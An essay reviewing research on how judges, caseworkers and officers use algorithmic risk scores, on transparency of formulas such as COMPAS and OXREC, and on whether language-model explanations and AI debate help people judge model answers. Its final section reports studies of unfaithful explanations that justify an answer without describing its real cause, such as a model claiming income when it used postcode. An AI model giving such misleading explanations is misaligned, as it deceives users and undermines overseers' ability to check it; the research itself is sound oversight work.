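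She jailed the 10 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so other judges released similar people. The researchers take everyone with a score up to some cut-off and calculate what share each judge released and what share of those got into trouble. If a judge released the whole group, her results show directly how often its members got into trouble. If no judge did, the researchers draw a line through the results for all 62 judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. They repeat this at many cut-offs to estimate how algorithms of different leniency would have done.

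The line reaches a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the tool recommended releasing, about 84% of the total. It reaches 14.7% for all defendants, also the rate a court could expect if it chose at random whom to release.

The judges did worse than either. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, and on average it was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure they also report in the published version. They estimate that 69% did worse than a random draw, but this figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

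The figures describe each judge's choices on average, so they don't mean that nine in ten overrides were wrong. A judge can make many good overrides and still do worse overall than if they had followed the score. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, so luck doesn't explain all of the poor results.

### How solid is the 90%?

Strangely, the estimates imply that the judges jailed people who were, on average, safer than the ones they released. The judges released 83% of defendants. If 15.9% of those got into trouble, and the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, then the rate for the jailed defendants would have been only about 9%.

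Some judges released little more than 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, yet the lenient judges saw no more misconduct on average. This suggests that the strict judges' additional detentions prevented little. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 21%, and they may have been riskier than those released.

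The result depends heavily on the extended line. If researchers instead assume the best or the worst about everyone in jail, without using the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. Under that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

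Judges might also have aims other than preventing misconduct, like the Virginia judges who gave young offenders lighter sentences despite high scores. This is less of a problem in this study because the city's law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers gave more weight to crimes that cost society more, the share of judges who did worse was about the same, at 91%.

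At a release rate of 84%, the algorithm beat a random draw by less than one percentage point. When a court releases most defendants, even a good ranking changes the outcome for few of them.

### What did the better judges do differently?

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but the data were too noisy to identify them exactly. To study them, Angelova and colleagues formed a looser group of "high-skill" judges, which included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges may well have done worse than the algorithm.

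These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, had similar politics and years of experience, and treated the facts behind the score in much the same way. But former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among these judges.

The two groups of judges differed in how they used information outside the score. The researchers modeled each group's usual decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered seems to have helped. The other judges did worse than their model and, for example, were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well.

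The other judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which police had arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was awaiting trial, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges showed no detectable change, although a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Among all judges, the drop was 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released hardly changed.

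In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, and less to race. Court records show that they required money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. Those conditions might prevent misconduct, in which case some of these judges' advantage came from how they handled the people they released rather than whom they released.

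All of the judges had the facts and the scoring rules. Rudin argued that an open model should help a judge combine the score with facts outside it, but most of these judges seem to have combined them badly. They might have done even worse with a black-box model, but nobody in the city had one, so there is no comparison.

### Judges facing an election

Public scrutiny may change how judges use a score without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little throughout.

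This fits the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame. In Kentucky they seemed to protect judges who released people, but before an election judges are safer from blame if they jail anyone the tool has marked as dangerous. The judges agreed with the tool more often without any clear gain in public safety, so a court that measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that decisions had improved.

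### Why did the judge do better in Wisconsin?

In the Dane County trial, following the recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions did. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but the two studies used different benchmarks. The Wisconsin researchers compared the commissioner's decisions with the unadjusted recommendations of the county's matrix, which favored cash bail much more often than he did. A stricter rule will usually impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants' risk well. Angelova and colleagues removed this disadvantage by having the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did. The PSA might have done better in Dane County under the same test.

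The studies also counted different errors. The Wisconsin result depended on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a rearrest. This matters less when the release rate is fixed, because each additional released person who gets into trouble replaces someone who would have behaved well. The Wisconsin study also compared signature bonds with cash bail, which some defendants pay, while the other study compared people who left jail with people who stayed.

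The officials also had different information. Dane County's commissioner heard from lawyers on both sides. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. These judges therefore had less to add to the score, which the city had developed itself and tested on its own defendants. Finally, the Wisconsin results come almost entirely from one commissioner. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the study may have happened to pick one of them.

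### A child-welfare score with missing data

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how officials respond to scores that are definitely wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

From August 2016, a tool showed workers a score from 1 to 20. The score combined a forecast of whether a child would later live outside the home with a forecast of whether someone would report the family again. If the first forecast reached 18, a flag appeared, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

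The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so many of the scores workers saw were wrong, though usually only slightly. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. When a report should have had a flag, workers investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

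Workers could have produced this pattern, which looks like error detection, without noticing any error. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, where the history was correct. A worker who relied on those and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern.

Workers made some use of the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58%. But they may have used only some of the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers considered extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. If Allegheny's workers did the same, showing them a score of 13 instead of 17 would have done little damage.

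In a later analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose displayed scores were too low were more likely to need services than other families with the same correct score, so workers would probably have investigated more of them even if the tool had worked properly. The main conclusion still holds, since workers clearly did not just follow the displayed score, but some of the apparent correction reflects which families the fault affected.

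The evidence is weaker for errors in the other direction. When the tool wrongly showed a flag, workers seemed to investigate more often than the cases warranted. Only 41 reports had such a flag, so this is only suggestive.

Workers avoided many of the tool's mistakes even though it showed them only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs could have helped or hurt. A worker who knew that a family had a long history with the county might have seen a zero for that history and discovered the fault. Or she might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

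### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Until 5 June 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement's risk tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. The agency then deliberately removed the option to recommend release. After the change, the tool referred two thirds fewer cases to supervisors and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%, though the people officers arrested are very unlikely to have become more dangerous overnight. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. If they had judged each case independently of the software, overrides would have risen sharply and releases would have stayed at about 10%. When officers did order a release, supervisors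 overruled them more often than before.

These results concern decisions and not what people did after release, so they can't show how many of the additional detentions were unnecessary.

### Information, instructions or supervisors?

Allegheny's call workers could draw on the call itself, the family's records and their own experience, since many had learned the job before the tool existed. Immigration officers may have had less to draw on, but that can't fully explain their behaviour. Hausman notes that before the change, they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Officers who simply trusted the software, or had no other information, would have followed both kinds of recommendation.

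Officers deferred to the tool when its recommendations matched the agency's preference for more detention. Hausman suggests that they lacked independence because their supervisors can reverse their decisions. They may also have agreed with the policy. *The Human Factor*, an article on the same tool, points to the agency's enforcement priorities and the political preferences of its officers.

Fear of blame could also explain both cases. A call worker who investigates a family despite a low score is being careful, while one who closes a flagged report takes a risk. An immigration officer takes a similar risk by releasing someone against the tool's advice. But the mid-Atlantic judges also risked blame, and they overrode more than half of the tool's recommendations to detain. They didn't need a supervisor's permission, which suggests independence matters. Allegheny's wrongly flagged reports also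 suggest this, though there were very few.

Independence makes officials more willing to override a score, but it doesn't make their overrides correct. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges were free to override the score and did so badly. The call workers had both freedom and good information, but no study has tested the effects of the two separately.

Staff can also change a score without recording an override. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems and found that some officers influenced the inputs when they disliked the likely result. For instance, the employment question in Virginia's tool depends on whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the defendant had tax documents for the job, because he thought the question was really about structured use of time. A judge who accepts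 such a score appears to follow the tool, even though an officer has already used discretion in producing it.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Evidence more favourable to overrides comes from Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines the recommended level of parole supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels. Officers followed the recommendation in 74% of cases, chose stricter supervision in 15% and lighter supervision in 11%.

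When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, the three-year rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when they followed the recommendation. When they chose lighter supervision, the rate did not change significantly. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion reduces crime when they add supervision, and saves resources without increasing crime when they reduce it. Powell works for the agency that employs the officers.

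A bail override can be judged against what the defendant would do if released, but a parole override changes how closely the person is supervised. Closer supervision might have reduced rearrests by the same amount for anyone who got it, in which case the officers showed no special skill in choosing whom to supervise. The lack of harm from lighter supervision is some evidence of skill, because if supervision prevents crime, reducing it should lead to more crime unless officers reduce it for people who don't need it.

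A simpler explanation for both results is that the people who got stricter supervision were already less likely to be rearrested. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose riskier people, so the true benefit should be larger than their estimate. These people did have more violent offences on their records, but they were also older on average and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes, which usually indicates a lower risk of rearrest. The estimated benefit shrank from 8 points to 5 as the researchers accounted for more of these differences, and it might shrink further if they could also account for facts only the officer knew.

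According to the paper, parolees were assigned to officers at random, but its main estimates compare people whose officers overrode the score with people whose officers didn't. Comparing officers who often add supervision with officers who rarely do would make better use of the random assignment. The agency could also test whether officers choose the right people by giving stricter supervision to some parolees at random and checking whether it helps them less than it helps the people officers pick.

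## What is transparency good for if it does not make judges more accurate?

The studies in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin compared decisions made with and without a score or a recommendation. None of the court studies described so far compared an open score with a secret one.

These courts used simple point systems with largely open formulas, so secrecy can't explain why the scores had such weak effects. The weak effects don't show that openness is worthless either, because being able to read the formula makes little difference to the decisions of a judge who hardly uses the score. Comparing different courts wouldn't settle whether openness helps. Wisconsin, for example, has used both COMPAS, which is secret, and the PSA, which is open, but it used COMPAS at sentencing and the PSA at first hearings, where judges make different decisions.

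Defenders of transparency can also argue that it mainly helps people other than the judge, and that it could do so even if judges predict no better. A defendant might find a wrong entry, a lawyer might dispute a factor, a researcher might audit the formula, and a developer might notice a dangerous rule.

### Can a defendant correct a wrong score?

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that it is unfair to make life-changing decisions with an error-prone system unless people have a right to a clear explanation that they can verify. In a 2018 preprint with the same title, they give the example of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only after the decision, and he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake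 had affected his score.

The shoplifter with a dismissed charge on his PSA report would have an easier time, because he could use the points table to show how much the mistake added to his score.

Rudin and colleagues conclude from the Rodríguez case that the scoring method must be open as well as the inputs. The case doesn't quite require that, because a right to make the agency correct the entry and rerun the software would have shown Rodríguez how much the mistake mattered without revealing the formula. An open formula, though, would have let him do the calculation himself, without the agency's cooperation.

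Transparency also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks for mistakes. The preprint describes a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. A defendant has no reason to point out a mistake in his favour, so somebody else has to look for it.

The number of COMPAS entries that need checking is disputed. Rudin's estimate that 73% of forms would contain an error assumed 130 entries and a 1% error rate for each. COMPAS's owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues themselves count at most 26 items behind the score for violent reoffending. At the same error rate, 23% of forms would have a mistake in at least one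 of those 26 entries (1 − 0.99²⁶).

### What did a court require?

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge could use a score from COMPAS, a risk tool whose method is secret, at sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The judge cited the score as one reason for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

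Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, because the company treated the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the inputs and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. The court upheld his sentence.

In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison a defendant or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders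 as high risk, and that nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.

A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful, but she cannot tell from them whether the score in front of her is too high or too low.

Secrecy also made it harder for the lawyers to argue about individual factors. Loomis objected to the use of gender, arguing that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin approved the use of gender without settling how COMPAS used it. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from the company.

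An open formula would have improved this argument, but it might not have changed the sentence. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. That may be true, but judges can't easily know how much a score influenced their decisions, and this judge had originally listed it among the reasons for the sentence.

Loomis and Rodríguez both failed to overturn a decision that involved a secret score. Two cases can't show how often defendants challenge scores, or whether they would win more often with an open one. To answer either question, researchers would need records of challenges from many courts, some with open scores and some with secret ones.

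### What can researchers find without the formula?

Outsiders have learned a fair amount about COMPAS, but slowly and with mistakes. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which each additional year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this with data from Broward County. They looked at people with no known record before their current arrest, who should have roughly the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation were right, the lowest scores would decline in a straight line with age. They estimated instead that each year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, 0.032 from then until about 50, and 0.021 after that.

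The relationship between age and risk score matters for the dispute about race because ProPublica's statistical model assumed it was a straight line. If the youngest defendants score higher than that line predicts, and black defendants are younger on average, the model may attribute to race a difference that is due to age. In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. After removing their estimate of the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues could predict the rest of the score almost as well without race as with it.

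Researchers who suspected that age has a nonlinear effect on COMPAS scores could not prove it, because they had none of the answers to the tool's 22 questions about work, education and drug use. Their reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), reports that the company called its printed equation an informal description rather than a technical one. They take this to mean that the effect probably is nonlinear. If the company had published the actual formula, anyone could have checked in a few minutes.

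Rudin and colleagues' search for wrong scores was less conclusive. One man had the lowest possible score for violence despite 28 prior charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon. The researchers argue that such a score should be impossible unless someone entered the data incorrectly or left something out. But the company behind COMPAS later pointed out that it counts arrests, not charges, and one arrest can lead to many charges. When the researchers recounted by arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. Some of the suspicious scores may therefore be correct, but nobody outside the company can tell which ones.

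Researchers can find some problems without seeing a tool's formula. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reject its conclusion that the tool is biased, but both sides could argue about error rates without knowing the weights. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the critics to whom Rudin and colleagues reply, similarly argues that simple statistics were enough to reveal unfairness in the results of two other systems, a health insurance algorithm and commercial face-analysis software. She adds that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to see in a simple model than in a black box.

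For this kind of audit, open data matter more than an open formula. Because ProPublica published its data and code, other people could find its mistakes. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the data. But good data are hard to get. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) shows that pretrial datasets can contain many measurement errors and biases, which an open formula would not fix.

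### A published formula that the software got wrong

Dutch probation officers use a score called OXREC when they advise courts and prosecutors about a suspect or offender. Its formula was public and fairly simple, but it still took years to discover that the software didn't follow it. The Dutch justice inspectorate examined OXREC in 2025. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) describes three faults in the software, which had produced incorrect predictions since the probation service adopted it in 2018. One fault was that some formulas were swapped, according to the inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026).

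The inspectorate estimated from simulations that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different, usually higher, risk category with the correct software. It did not investigate how much the errors changed the officers' advice or what courts did with that advice.

Inspectors were able to find this error because the formula was public and they could compare the software with it. But reading the formula alone would not have revealed the error. Someone had to examine the program that officers were using, and apparently nobody did so for about seven years.

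An outside critic, the law professor Gijs van Dijck, had also warned in 2020 that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service decided that there was no discrimination and took no action. The inspectorate later found that two of the score's factors, a neighbourhood score and income, could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. Openness helped critics make their case, but the service didn't have to respond until an inspectorate got involved.

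The inspectorate said officers learned too little about how OXREC worked to judge when its score was less reliable. An internal podcast told them that their own judgement without OXREC was no better than tossing a coin. As in Pennsylvania, making the formula public did not ensure that the people using the score understood it.

### The asthma rule

The clearest benefit of a readable model comes from medicine, where one helped its developers. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit high-risk ones to hospital. The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. The researchers also trained a model made of simple rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

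The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered pneumonia very dangerous for people with asthma, so they treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care. The patients also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use, since it might have learned the same pattern, and chose logistic regression, a less accurate method.

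Testing the neural network's accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. The patients with asthma would also have received intensive treatment and had a low death rate, so the dangerous rule would have looked correct.

Reading one simple model didn't reveal everything either. According to a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the data contained similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule-based model missed. Researchers found them only with a newer kind of readable model, and they believe the neural network had learned them too. Developers can edit the newer models to remove such patterns.

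A court score could go wrong in the same way. Suppose pretrial officers phone every homeless defendant the day before a hearing, so few of them miss it. A model trained on these records might give defendants a lower risk score for being homeless. If the court then stopped phoning because the scores were so low, more of them would miss their hearings. A developer who could read the model might notice this problem without publishing anything, but only if she knew about the phone calls or asked someone who did.

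### Trade secrets, gaming and partial disclosure

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their models secret, since they may not invest in a model that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept this in general but argue that courts don't need the investment, because academics have built equally accurate open models at no cost to the justice system.

The company behind COMPAS also says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. That access did not help much in Loomis, where even the state's lawyer could not explain how the score worked. Rudin and colleagues say in their 2020 reply that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let defendants read the formula while legally protecting the company against copying.

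Another objection is that people will game a score if they know how it works. The risk depends on the inputs. A defendant can't change his age or erase a conviction, and if he attends hearings to keep his score low, that is the behavior the court wants. Answers to interview questions are easier to manipulate. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, and a defendant may guess which answer sounds better even if he doesn't know the weights. The Appeal, a news site that covers criminal justice, notes that questionnaires and training manuals are freely available even for some of the most secretive tools. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers limited protection.

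A company might also try to explain each decision truthfully without revealing the whole model. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose a way to do this for models made of if-then rules, mainly for lending and insurance. They call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the model applied to the person, even if it adds other conditions that are true of the person. Their method picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible, which makes it harder for a competitor to reconstruct the model.

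Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. The lender could truthfully tell a 20-year-old applicant that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger, since it does refuse everyone in that group. But she might then think she will qualify when she turns 21, when in fact she will still be refused if her income stays below $5,000.

She can check both facts, but can't tell whether correcting either would help. Her age makes no difference. If the lender has her income wrong and corrects it, another rule might still exclude her, and Zhong and colleagues say explanations should warn about this. A defendant with this kind of explanation but no right to a new calculation would be in much the same position as Rodríguez.

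### Who needs to see the formula?

Several of these benefits are available without publishing a formula, as the table shows.

| Purpose | Access needed | Must the formula be readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong entry | The person's own inputs and a new calculation | No |
| Compare error rates between groups | Scores and outcomes for many people | No |
| Check that the software follows the formula | The software and the intended formula | Yes, for auditors |
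| Find a dangerous rule before using the model | The model and expert knowledge of the data | Yes, for developers and experts |
| Dispute how much a factor counts | The factors and their weights | Yes, for both sides' lawyers |
| Combine the score with an outside fact | The points behind this score | Yes, for the judge |
| Debate whether the score is fair | The whole formula | Yes, for the public |

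The strongest argument for publishing how a risk score works is that it helps public debate. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses only age and predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or younger. Among people who were not rearrested, it wrongly predicts an arrest about 10 percentage points more often for black defendants than for white ones, because the black defendants in Broward County were younger. COMPAS has a somewhat larger gap. Everyone can see what causes the gap in the age model, so people can argue directly about whether courts should count youth against a defendant, whereas with COMPAS they first have to argue about what is in the score.

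Confidential access works for an inspectorate or a developer, but it is harder to arrange for a judge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites earlier rulings that a defendant must have a chance to respond to the information a court uses to sentence him. If a judge used a points table to adjust a score, the defendant would have a strong claim to see the table too.

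## Do explanations help people judge the answers of language models?

A judge can see how the PSA calculates a score by reading its points table. A language model's calculation uses billions of numbers, and nobody can follow it by hand. The model can write a few clear sentences explaining its answer, but these are also model output, and they may make a good case for the answer without describing how the model reached it.

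*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful to the model. Suppose a model turns down a loan applicant because of her postcode but writes that her income is too low. A clerk who checks her income will find that it is low and have no reason to ask about the postcode. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails.

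Some models write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can influence the answer, but it can still leave out something that mattered. It is hard to measure how often this happens. Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness, or how accurately the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer, are reliable.

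The experiments with human readers mostly ask a more practical question, which is what people do with the text.

### The same answer in three tones

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Half guessed from census records whether someone's income was above a threshold, and half guessed whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. In each half, 40 people saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

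The instructions required the model to give its prediction before explaining it. Language models write from beginning to end, so the explanation can't have contributed to the prediction. It could still describe the real reasons, but the procedure didn't ensure that. The style of the explanation also made almost no difference to the predictions, which were the same in all three styles for 56 of 58 census records and 55 of 58 students. A reader who found one version more convincing was therefore responding to the writing, since the model was no more likely to be right.

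Accuracy didn't change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though the researchers had expected it to fall. People who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw predictions alone. The increase was only borderline significant for persuasive explanations and smaller still for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

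People who saw predictions alone followed them more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Explanations seem to have weakened this ability to tell good advice from bad. Following of wrong predictions rose as much as following of right ones, and in some groups more. This was an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming, but it would help explain why accuracy stayed flat. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If people follow all its predictions five points more often, their accuracy changes by

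0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

which groups of 80 people judging 20 cases each could easily miss.

Neither task gave readers much to check, because a student's record doesn't show for certain whether he passed. That may be why the results look worse than those from Cohen and colleagues' law school questions, where students could check the explanation against the text.

### When does agreeing more often pay?

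Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the two kinds of reliance separately, with a newer model. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car from the photographs and technical details, and half the participants also saw its written explanation. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the model's verdict was correct for 75% of them.

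With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.52). In the formula for joint accuracy, where q is the share of advice that is right, the explanations changed accuracy by

4.7q − 2.3(1 − q) = 7q − 2.3 points

This is positive when q is above 2.3 / 7, or about 33%. The table shows what the same rates would mean for models of different quality.

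| Share of advice that is right | Joint accuracy without explanations | Joint accuracy with explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.5% | 46.9% | −0.6 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 56.2% | +1.2 |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 62.4% | 65.4% | +3.0 |
| 95% | 68.4% | 72.8% | +4.4 |

Only the 75% row describes something that happened. The other rows don't account for the fact that people would probably follow a 95% accurate model more often once they had seen how good it was.

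The break-even point of 33% is also very uncertain because it depends on the small drop in corrections. The published margin of error runs from a drop of roughly eight points to a rise of roughly four. With a drop of eight points and the same gain on right advice, the break-even point would be about 63%. If corrections rose, explanations would help however inaccurate the model was.

By this measure, explanations usually help a little, because most models that people consult are right more than a third of the time. But the measure counts every mistake equally. At 75% accuracy, explanations led people to accept about 3.5 more right answers and about 0.6 more wrong ones per 100 cases. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, these explanations did more harm than good. With or without explanations, participants would have done better by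 always accepting the model's answer.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. When the verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice more often than those who didn't (80.0% against 70.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). The break-even point is higher here, at about 58%. Agreement was not a good reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had made the model equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them hardly changed what people did.

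### Explanations or the evidence itself

An alternative is to show people what the model read and let them judge it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The model was wrong on half of the claims. For each claim, participants could use the model's verdict or say that more research was needed, and everyone could open the two documents the model had relied on.

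The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays. The first gave the model's reasons for its verdict. The second explained why the model was certain or uncertain, using the passages that had most affected its certainty. The third gave only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
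| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Share of documents opened in full sets | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The last row gives the share of people who opened every document they were offered.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts (p = 0.16), but people who got an explanation opened significantly fewer documents. The explanation seems to have replaced some of their checking without detectably changing their decisions. The explanations of uncertainty came closer to describing what had influenced the model, and some readers found them contradictory and confusing.

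Participants said they used the documents more than anything else on the screen, and Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is essential. But the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every participant had them. People accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though the documents were one click away.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied what people saw. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini models had written for users, and built a checking model that searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or not. The checking model was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those 280, a majority vote of people working alone was right 71.3% of the time. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall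 accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. People relied too much on the model when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped where the model was right and didn't hurt where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, a rare result in which people and the model together did better than either alone.

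As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays with verdicts and reasoning began to make them worse at it. A single-session experiment would not have shown this change.

### Two arguments instead of one

A person who reads one explanation sees only the case for the model's answer. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

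Experiments in 2022 found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success, using human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and a judge who had not read it answered a question about it using their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser. Debate no longer had this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

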